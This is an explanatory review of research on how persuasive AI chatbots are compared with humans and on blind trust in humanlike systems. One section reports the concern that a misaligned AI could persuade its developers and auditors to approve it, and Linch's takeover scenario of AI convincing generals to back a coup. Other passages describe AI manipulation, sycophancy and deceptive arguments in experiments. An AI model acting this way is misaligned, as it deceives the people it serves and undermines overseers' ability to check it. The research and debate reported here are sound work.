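# How persuasive AI agents are compared with humans, and the risk of blind trust in personified systems

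## What persuasion, trust and personification mean, and how each is measured

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that reply in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Most now run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. People consult chatbots about health, money, politics and their private lives, and two lines of research examine how this influences them. In persuasion studies, volunteers discuss an issue with a chatbot and researchers measure how much their opinions change, often comparing the chatbot with human persuaders given the same task. Older research on trust, from the field of human–computer interaction, examines whether a name, a face or a warm voice leads people to rely on a machine more than its past performance justifies.

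The worry that connects AI persuasion with blind trust in personified systems is that an AI could argue better than any person, seem like a friend, and go unchecked. Whether this worry is justified depends on four separate things: how persuasive an AI is, how human it seems, how much people trust it, and whether they follow it when it is wrong. Each has its own measure, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the others.

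### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone thinks or does through communication that the person is free to reject. The persuader is the human or AI trying to change a person's mind, and the persuadee is that person. Coercion takes away the freedom to reject by using a threat that leaves only one sensible option. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. For example, a chatbot is persuading when it sets out a pension plan's fees, but manipulating if it invents a deadline to hurry the customer into signing.

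Researchers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or its opposite. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use persuasion to cover both rational persuasion, which works through facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which includes deception. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, reserve the word for offering reasons that a person can evaluate, as does Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The choice of definition matters mainly for interpreting experiments, because a measured change of opinion doesn't show how the persuader caused it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instructed a model to use manipulative tactics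 but still called their outcome "persuasive efficacy", because the people who changed their minds may have responded to honest arguments in the same conversation.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes cases that fit this definition badly, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone. Nagging is done openly, but it is commonly considered manipulation. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which includes nagging but leaves out a con artist's deception. Others define it as trickery, which has the opposite problem. Counting all non-rational influence as manipulation is far too broad,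 since that would include graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to a job interview. Philosophers also disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates patients by deliberately saying that an operation has "a 90% survival rate" rather than "a 10% fatality rate". The surgeon has to use one wording or the other, and some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose the operation when they hear the first.

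Susser and colleagues require a manipulator to act intentionally, but it is unclear what that would mean for a language model. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They would ascribe intent to a system when its behaviour makes sense as the product of planning towards an objective, though they concede that there is no agreed test for this. They also point out that a system can learn to manipulate without any designer wanting it to, for instance by imitating manipulative text or by learning whatever earns approval and clicks. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem of intent by defining manipulative output as output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Their definition doesn't require intention or concealment,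 so it can be applied to a transcript. It is still hard to apply because a chatbot can mix manipulation with sound argument in one paragraph, like El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body.

Persuasion can also be harmful in its process or its outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their judgement, even when the result is good. Rational persuasion can still end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who, for sound reasons, gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. Akbulut and colleagues turned this distinction into two measurements. Propensity is how often a model's messages contain manipulative cues, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change compared with a baseline.

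### How a persuasion experiment works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the standard design. The team came largely from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Persuadees first rated their agreement with a policy position on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Software then randomly assigned each persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an active control, which is a similar conversation on an unrelated subject (here, a non-political chat with ChatGPT-4o). The two parties typed in turn, for at most ten turns each, and the persuadee then rated the policy again. Persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

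Random assignment ensures that the groups differ only by chance before the conversations begin. The active control accounts for everything else that might shift a rating, such as second thoughts on seeing the same question twice or a change in mood after a 15-minute chat.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Raw change | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 40 | 54 | +14 | 12 |
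| Human persuader | 40 | 49 | +9 | 7 |
| Active control | 40 | 42 | +2 | n/a |

The control group rose by 2 points with nobody trying to persuade it, so neither persuader's effect includes those 2 points. The AI's effect is 54 − 42 = 12 percentage points and the human's is 49 − 42 = 7, so the AI's advantage is 5 percentage points. The AI's 12-point effect is an average and does not mean that 12% of people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or one person in five might have moved by 60 and the rest not at all.

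Real groups never start out exactly alike, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated their effects with a regression that adjusts for each persuadee's first rating, the issue under discussion and the number of earlier conversations the persuadee had held. The regression also accounts for the same people taking part in more than one conversation. This matters most for the human persuaders. In one of the studies, 19 professional canvassers held 975 conversations, so the sample of human persuaders was much smaller than the number of conversations.

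Effects from different studies are comparable only if their control groups are comparable. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read one-sided information cards chosen by the researchers. They therefore measured what a conversation with a partisan AI adds to partisan reading, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a persuasive conversation compared with no persuasion at all.

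Some studies measure outcomes other than attitudes. In another study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each persuadee a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to charity after the conversation, so an effect of one point means one extra penny per person. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit in principle and then to commit money. Even small donations are a stronger test of persuasion than a slider rating, because participants have to give up money.

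Many such experiments also record the conversation. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these claims with an automated procedure that extracts each one and checks it by web search.

### Trust, reliance and blind trust

Trust is a person's expectation that a system is competent and well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, and researchers measure it by observing behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and they stress this distinction because people's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. A clerk facing a deadline may accept suggestions from software she thinks poorly of, and a patient who admires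 a chatbot may still call the doctor. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons for reliance that have little to do with trust.

Persuasion is also distinct from trust. A person can come to share a chatbot's view of a tax without trusting it on anything else, or take its word on a drug dose without having had an opinion to change. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) is one of the few experiments to measure trust, persuasion and reliance as three outcomes. It measured reliance by whether participants approved or rejected something after talking to the AI.

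Relying on a system is often sensible, so the amount of reliance alone does not show whether people are making a mistake. They can err by rejecting good advice, called under-reliance, or by accepting bad advice, called over-reliance. Blind trust means following a system without checking it. Despite its name, it is a behaviour, usually measured as the share of the system's wrong advice that people follow.

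Suppose an AI adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. She has followed 91% of the advice overall, including 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Her rate of blind trust is therefore 75%, which is easy to miss if only the overall figure is reported, because 91% seems reasonable for a fairly good adviser. Her own judgement added almost nothing. She made 81 correct decisions (76 right answers accepted and 5 wrong ones rejected), and would have made 80 if she had accepted every answer.

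Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, showed 320 participants descriptions of people, each with an AI's prediction about that person. One description, for example, gave a student's study time and family background, and the AI predicted whether the student passed. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the prediction, in either a neutral or a more persuasive style. The AI was right about 70% of the time. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers compared how often people followed correct predictions with how often they followed incorrect ones.

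A participant in that experiment who would have guessed "pass" anyway is counted the same as one who deferred to the machine. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, raises this objection to simple counts of advice followed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adopted one remedy, which is to have people answer before they see the advice, then measure how often they switch when the advice differs from their answer. If the invented user had already reached the same wrong answer on her own in 6 of the 20 bad cases, only 14 disagreements remain. She switched to the wrong answer in 9 of those, a rate of 64% instead of 75%. Only those 9 cases meet a stricter definition of over-reliance that *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) quotes from earlier work, which requires that the person would have chosen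 better alone. A probable drawback of the remedy is that writing down an answer first makes people think about the question, which few do before asking a chatbot.

Counting how often people follow wrong advice has two weaknesses, even when done carefully. Some people who follow wrong advice did check it and were still fooled. Researchers also need to know which advice is wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, and that advice on careers or relationships has no agreed standard of correctness. Records of everyday chats do not solve these problems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that they preserve what users type next but reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions.

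### Personification and the sense of a human presence

Personification means deliberately giving a system human traits. In text, the cues are a human name, a job title such as "tutor", a life story, first-person speech and expressions of feeling. A voice adds intonation. Avatars and robots can add a face, gaze, gesture and touch, and El-Sayed and colleagues list all four among the features that encourage people to see a machine as human. Personification is convenient to study because designers can switch most of these cues on or off. Researchers build one version of a system with the cue and one without, then randomly assign people to them.

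Perceived anthropomorphism is how human a system seems to its user, whatever its design, and only the user can report it. Source belief is what a person thinks about who is speaking, in particular whether it is a human or an AI. The two are easy to confuse, but someone may know that a companion app is software and still find it warm and considerate, and someone else may chat with a nameless text box that has no personified features and assume a person is typing. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human. They also did not ask persuadees which they believed, because most took part several times and the question might have affected later conversations. They did ask them to rate how human-like the partner was. In a design of that kind, a high rating could mean either that the persuadee thought the partner was a person or that they thought it was a machine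 that writes like one.

Two other terms describe how a system behaves more than how it appears. A relationship-seeking AI behaves like a friend, for example by expressing affection or saying that it missed the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Even a system with no humanlike features, such as a plain search box, could be sycophantic.

People respond socially to machines with very little prompting. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in a typed sentence and used fixed rules to turn them into a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", it replied "your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that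 she could talk to it alone. The episode troubled him so much that he became a critic of his own field. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford studied such responses in experiments, under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if out of politeness. Participants generally denied that they would do this. Nass and Reeves concluded that a few social cues automatically trigger social habits, even when people don't believe anyone is there.

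That account does not explain why one person talks to a vacuum cleaner and another never would. In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain the difference. First, what people know about humans comes to mind most easily, and they apply it to anything that resembles a human closely enough. Second, people want to understand and predict what is around them, and treating an erratic machine as if it had wishes is one way to do so. Third, people want company, so lonely people should see humanity in objects more readily. On this theory, the same cue can produce very different levels of perceived anthropomorphism in two users.

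Psychologists have a standard model of persuasion, summarised in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026). People who are motivated and able to think take a "central route" and weigh the arguments. Others take a "peripheral route" and go by surface signs, such as how attractive the speaker is. If a friendly face persuades people, it would do so by the peripheral route. A long list of facts might too, because a reader who does not examine the arguments can still be impressed by how many there are.

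## Four views of the danger

Researchers and commentators disagree about how dangerous persuasive, humanlike AI is and what makes it dangerous. Some fear the persuasive skill itself, because it gives power to whoever controls the system. Critics of humanlike design worry more about misplaced trust, which a system can gain without arguing well. Sceptics think experiments exaggerate the threat, because few people outside a study will sit through a chatbot's argument. Some researchers who measured AI's persuasive power see a possible benefit, because the chatbots in their studies changed minds mainly by presenting evidence.

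### Influence will flow to whoever controls the best persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues observe that societies settle many decisions through contests of persuasion, such as rival campaigns courting the same voters or charities competing for the same donors. The outcome has always depended partly on the motivation and skill of the people on each side. They conclude from their trials against experts that AI now out-persuades even trained humans in text conversation. If so, these contests could depend on which side has the better AI, and a campaign with a weak case and an excellent model could beat one with a strong case and gifted advocates.

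They describe two ways this could concentrate influence, one of which benefits the users of AI. Large companies, political campaigns and governments already spend heavily on changing minds, and they can most easily afford the best systems. An AI that persuades better than professionals can also replace them, so a campaign could argue with far more people than it could hire staff to reach. Scammers and propagandists would gain too, because a shortage of workers has also limited them.

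Persuasive AI can also benefit the companies that build it, even if everyone has equal access. Suppose both sides in a referendum use the same model. Their advantages cancel out, but the developer still decides which positions the model will argue for. If the model argues slightly better for one side, its conversations across the country will all favor that side, and the campaigns may not notice.

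Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that persuasion could become so cheap that small charities and grassroots activists could compete with richer rivals. Whether influence concentrates therefore depends on how scarce good AI persuaders are. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that training a model specifically to persuade, and instructing it how to argue, mattered more than the model's size. This suggests that a group without the largest models could still build a strong persuader, which weakens the case for concentration. But LSE's news article about the research, *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, warns that unscrupulous actors could use the approach to promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest in rival countries.

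A persuasive AI might also act against the people responsible for it. Developers and auditors check AI systems partly by questioning them and reading their accounts of their own work. A system with goals its developers never intended could persuade these people to approve it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the dangers, and the AI Security Institute says it studies persuasion partly because AI could influence what people think and do. An AI would need to convince far fewer people to sway an audit than to sway an election, and auditors already read what it writes as part of their job.

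Governments have long depended on expert advisers with their own agendas, and they have mostly coped. That is somewhat reassuring as long as officials understand a subject well enough to challenge the advice, but it would be much less so if AI systems did work that was too fast or too technical for any overseer to judge independently.

Linch (2026) makes the most far-reaching version of the argument in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Linch argues that AI's social influence is already within the human range, that it could soon far exceed that of the best humans, and that this would be a key ability in many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover. Linch has in mind systems substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not hypnosis or irresistible arguments. Such a system could convince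 each of a country's generals that all the others supported a coup, which might lead them all to support it. Even without a takeover, Linch fears that superhuman persuaders could spread false beliefs just when people most need to think clearly about AI, or lock in values that people would have abandoned on reflection.

Linch counts lying, emotional pressure and sycophancy as persuasion, though many other writers would call them manipulation. Experiments in which a chatbot argues about a policy test only a small part of what Linch means by persuasion. The premise that AI will soon surpass the best human persuaders is the most open to doubt, because it is a forecast. Linch thinks today's systems are more persuasive than ordinary people but less persuasive than professionals in real-world settings, and now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research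 is fully automated.

### Human-likeness earns trust that a system has not merited

Critics of humanlike design worry that it can lead people to trust an AI too much, whether or not the AI argues well. People judge whether someone is competent and well-meaning partly from cues such as fluent speech, warmth and attentive replies. In a human, these cues are imperfect evidence of understanding and goodwill. A machine can produce them without having either, so people may expect more of it than it can deliver and stop checking what it tells them.

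Weizenbaum developed his version of this argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a decade after ELIZA. He had not expected that brief exposure to such a simple program could induce what he called delusional thinking in normal people. He was even more dismayed that some psychiatrists saw the program as the beginning of automated therapy. He concluded that people should ask what computers ought to do as well as what they can do. He thought machines should not take over roles that depend on respect, understanding and love between people. This objection goes beyond unmerited trust, because it would apply even to a machine therapist that gave excellent advice.

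The dispute returned in the 1990s, when software companies began putting characters on screen. Microsoft Bob, released in 1995, had cartoon guides that led people around a virtual house. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, favoured "direct manipulation", in which people act on visible objects and immediately see the result, as when they drag a file into a folder. He argued that people who operate a tool can predict what it will do and remain responsible for what they do with it. In his view, a humanlike agent leads people to expect understanding it does not have and makes it unclear who is to blame for a mistake. He also pointed out that such products kept failing commercially, including Bob and cash machines with names like Tillie the Teller.

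In 1997 Shneiderman publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who built software agents. Maes argued that computers now held too much information, and served too many untrained people, for users to do everything by hand, so they would have to delegate. But she added that an agent needs no face or personality, so she and Shneiderman disagreed less about personification than about delegation. Brenda Laurel had defended the use of characters in a 1990 essay, *Interface Agents: Metaphors with Character*. She argued that people are good at guessing how a character will act from its visible traits, so a well-chosen character makes a program easier to predict, the opposite of what Shneiderman claimed.

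Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a different objection in *Agents of Alienation* (1995). He thought people make an agent look intelligent by lowering their own standards. Someone who believes an agent knows her taste in music may, without noticing, narrow her taste to match its crude model of her. He also predicted that once people got their information through agents, advertisers would focus on controlling the agents. This prediction connects the criticism of humanlike software to the fear of concentrated influence, because whoever controls a trusted agent can decide what it recommends.

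Large language models imitate human conversation far better than earlier systems did. In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025), Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West argue that warnings against treating chatbots as human will increasingly fail because the systems now converse so much like people. They fear large-scale deception and manipulation, since the systems can also write persuasively and infer a user's traits from text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned in an essay that year about "seemingly conscious AI", which would combine fluent language with a personality, a memory of past conversations and claims to have experiences. Suleyman sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious, but thinks the appearance alone would lead many people to form attachments to AI and campaign for its rights. He wants companies to avoid designing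 AI that seems conscious.

Unlike an advertisement, a conversation can also continue for months. El-Sayed and colleagues trace the new risks of AI persuasion to this prolonged back-and-forth. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025) thinks that some features of chatbots make people feel they are in a relationship rather than a transaction, and that AI can then influence them without any deliberate effort. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute treats relationship-seeking as a separate form of influence, one of three core capabilities alongside deception and persuasion. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) takes a position similar to Shneiderman's. It argues that chatbots give users an illusion of control, and calls for more AI that doesn't work through conversation.

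Defenders of humanlike design reply that conversation is the one interface everybody knows. A person who can't navigate a benefits website can still ask a question and say that the answer made no sense. Warmth can comfort people who are lonely or frightened. It can also make them more willing to seek help, since someone ashamed of a debt or a drinking problem may tell a patient machine before telling a receptionist. Timothy Bickmore and his colleagues at Northeastern University built an animated nurse that explained discharge instructions to hospital patients, including many who struggled with medical documents. Many patients preferred it to a doctor or nurse, partly because it never hurried them. Peter, Riemer and West accept that humanlike systems have such benefits, for example by making complicated information in medicine or education easier to understand.

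The defenders can accept that human traits make people trust a system more. They think people often trust useful systems too little, in which case extra trust corrects a mistake. But a friendly voice sounds the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so it could easily make people follow more of both. Whether this helps overall would depend on how reliable the system is and how much harm its errors do.

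### Attention is scarce and opinions are stubborn

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can change minds in experiments. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder. The political scientist John Zaller made a similar distinction in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that people must receive a message before they can accept it.

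The effects of the steps multiply, so one weak step limits the result however strong the others are. In an invented example, a campaign's chatbot moves everyone who finishes a conversation by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only one voter in fifty finishes one. The average voter moves by 0.2 points, and if a quarter of the effect survives until election day, that leaves 0.05 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.1, while getting ten times as many voters to finish a conversation would raise it to 0.5. This is why sceptics are not very impressed when a new model argues better than the last one.

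Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up and agree to pay attention to long, detailed messages, whereas a doorstep canvasser has to win people's attention before they shut the door. Participants' willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

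Kalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that the chatbots people already use can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, because the user can change the subject or close the window. They conclude, partly from their own field experiment, that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Some of the researchers behind the large persuasion experiments share part of this caution. According to LSE, they think there are probably psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded, and that the long, information-dense conversations that persuade best may be among the hardest to bring about in real life.

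Tadepalli also argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency could use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. He finds almost none in elections or on social media. This is weaker than his argument about attention, because election results have many causes, which could hide a modest effect, and a successful covert operation might never be discovered. He limits his claim to political and social media persuasion, which leaves out, for example, an AI that runs a platform and decides what its users see.

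One reply is that small effects add up. University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* argues that even if each AI-generated message has only a modest effect, producing them in large volumes makes it harder to keep online information trustworthy. But more messages don't give voters more time to read them, so volume can't fully make up for scarce attention. A better reply is that some AI systems already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Scarce attention is a serious obstacle for a campaign trying to reach strangers, but a much smaller one for a company whose assistant people already use every day. Sceptics who doubt such a company's influence have to argue instead that opinions are stubborn and that users are free to change the subject.

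### Persuasion by evidence can leave people better informed

The hopeful view draws heavily on the work of Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning and then tests it. People are not especially gullible, and strong arguments move them more than weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones. Once AI has made arguments almost effortless to produce, their quality matters more than the effort of making them, which should favour the truth. The sceptics' case also relies on people not being especially gullible, since people who resist weak arguments are hard to persuade in large numbers.

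AI may be unusually good at correcting false beliefs because people hold them for their own particular reasons. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave needs an answer about the flag, not a general lecture on the space programme. Even an experienced human debunker can't have every such answer ready. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, describe language models as a way of querying humanity's collective knowledge, which lets them rebut almost any conspiracy theory quickly and clearly. They argue that relevant facts and evidence mattered most, citing earlier work in which the same approach succeeded even when people believed they were talking to a human expert. If that is right, the facts changed people's minds, and the AI didn't need any special authority as a machine.

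Supporters of this view also ask what AI persuasion replaces. Ben Tappin, who co-led the research that LSE reported, makes asking this question a rule in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* and applies it to flattering chatbots. A voter who spends ten minutes with a chatbot that gets some facts wrong may still be better informed than if she had watched attack advertisements for ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same comparison, because much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. They add that the benefit depends on how accurate the AI is and on whether people can absorb a rapid stream of claims without losing track of what matters.

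The most serious difficulty is that a claim may only need to look like a fact to persuade people. A persuader that can invent evidence can choose whatever would be most convincing, while an honest one is limited to what is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested both and found no consistent advantage for truth in changing beliefs. Their explanation is that "people cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". They still think AI can favour accurate beliefs, but only if its developers build it to do so. Even a chatbot that never states a falsehood can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering.

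The hopeful view has therefore come to depend on the same developers whose power worries those who fear concentrated influence. Commentators have also asked whether AI could moderate public debate more generally. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, credits John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, Dylan Matthews and Dan Williams with earlier writing on the question. Kotran, who says his writing tends towards realism, if not pessimism, answers "definitely maybe".

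### Where the views conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when each view is applied only to its own subject. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss concentrated influence, scarce attention and better-informed citizens in the same paper without contradicting themselves. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, worries about future systems but agrees with Tadepalli that present ones have had little visible effect outside experiments. Scarce attention may protect elections but not an auditor, whose job requires close attention. It also doesn't limit companion chatbots, because people return to them by choice. Someone could therefore consistently believe that AI canvassers are mostly harmless but AI companions are not.

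Other disagreements are real. If AI persuades through facts alone, removing its name and face would make it no less persuasive, and critics of humanlike design would have to show that the harm comes through reliance or attachment instead. If true claims persuade better than invented ones, developers have less power to push the public wherever they like. And if opinions barely move in ordinary use, even a company with a billion users has less political influence than its reach suggests. These conflicts turn on questions of fact:

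1. **Does AI persuade better than people do?** The fear of concentrated influence depends heavily on this. The criticism of humanlike design does not, since ELIZA won people's confidence without making any arguments.
2. **What makes AI persuasive, and does it favour the truth?** If invented evidence works as well as real evidence, the hopeful view depends on what developers allow their models to say.
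3. **Does it matter whether people know they are talking to an AI?** If people trust chatbots because they mistake them for humans, telling them should help. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports a complication. People argued less with a partner they believed to be an AI, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.
4. **Do names, faces, voices and bodies make AI more trusted and more persuasive?** Shneiderman's plainer designs would protect people from misplaced trust only if these features create it.
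5. **When do people follow an AI that is wrong or working against them?** Both the auditor's problem and the defence of friendly design depend on whether people still notice bad advice from a system they trust.
6. **What happens when people form a relationship with an AI?** Attachment could provide the repeated, willing attention that sceptics think AI persuaders lack.
7. **Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life?** Simon and Tadepalli expect most of it to disappear, whereas Linch expects more capable systems to close the gap.
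8. **What would protect people from manipulation and blind trust?** Suleyman would remove the signs of a conscious mind, while Costello, Pelrine and colleagues would hold models to the truth. A chatbot could satisfy either demand and still fail the other.

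## Does AI persuade better than people do?

In typed conversations between strangers, the best AI systems now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Most earlier experiments found AI about as persuasive as people or slightly more so. In comparisons over the phone and on shopping websites, AI has usually done as well as people or worse.

### Early contests

In a 2023 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many earlier studies, Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang found little overall difference between how persuasive AI and humans were, but most of the AI systems in those studies were far simpler than today's chatbots.

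In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 and eight American political consultants write short messages for or against vaccine mandates, the deportation of illegal immigrants and the claim that US elections are rigged. They then measured the views of 4,955 Americans, most of whom had read three of the messages. GPT-4's messages moved readers 2 to 3 points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' did. Nearly all of this lead came from right-wing positions, such as opposition to vaccine mandates, where GPT-4 was ahead by 6 points. On left-wing positions the consultants did about as well as the model. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been bad at arguing for things they opposed. The format may also have been unfamiliar to them, as people who usually write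 slogans or speeches, often in teams and over several weeks.

In a live debate, unlike in a single written message, a persuader can respond to objections. Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested this setting in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which people debated by text with either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the persuaders received a few facts about their opponent, such as age and political leaning. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the humans only when it had these facts.

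Human debaters in such experiments usually gained nothing by winning. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid theirs for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others had a chat partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the partner had to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

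Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 68% of the time when the partner was Claude and 60% of the time when it was a human. Many would have given the same answer anyway, so the table compares their share of correct answers with the share among people who took the quiz alone.

| Partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
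| Paid human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude was better than the humans at both tasks, and its lead was larger when it deceived. Its false arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as the humans' did.

But payment doesn't seem to have made the human persuaders try very hard. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on, from about 13 points on the first question to perhaps 4 on the last. When quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. Resisting a human partner's wrong argument had no such effect. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, Liu and colleagues found that it had a significant lead over the first experiment's humans only in deception.

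### Why the average came out at zero

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz experiment. The studies had 17,422 participants in all. Some measured attitudes on a five-point scale and others measured compliance, so the researchers converted every result to a common unit called Hedges' g:

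g = (average result for AI − average result for humans) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much participants differ from one another, and g includes a small correction for small samples. The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25, a g of 0.02 would be half a point in AI's favour, and the top of the interval would be a little over 2 points.

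This could mean that AI and humans are equally persuasive everywhere, or that AI is more persuasive in some settings and less persuasive in others. The statistic I² helps to distinguish these possibilities. Results would vary by chance even if AI's true advantage were the same in every study, because each study samples different people. I² estimates the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain. Here it was 76%, so most of the variation probably reflects real differences between the studies. The pooled figure therefore averages results from dissimilar studies, and a campaign manager can learn little from it about any one setting. I² doesn't measure how large the differences are, because in very large studies even small differences can produce a high I².

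Hölbling and colleagues tried to identify the settings that favour AI. They tested the AI model, the subject and whether the persuader sent a single message or held a conversation, and none of these made a significant difference alone. Together, in one statistical model, they explained 82% of the variation between studies, and AI's performance relative to people was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. That would be a large effect, but the statistical model estimated six numbers from only 12 results and could have fitted almost any pattern. In the model, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that it may be overfitted.

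The more serious problem is that the studies are old. The search for them ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven also used only a single written message, so we can infer very little from the average about a long conversation with a model released in 2026.

### Against champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much tougher test between October 2025 and May 2026. Across four experiments, 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments covered ten British policy positions, and the AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information, because *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had found this instruction to be the most effective.

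They also tried hard to find good human opponents. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. Canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from Prolific, an online pool of research volunteers | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
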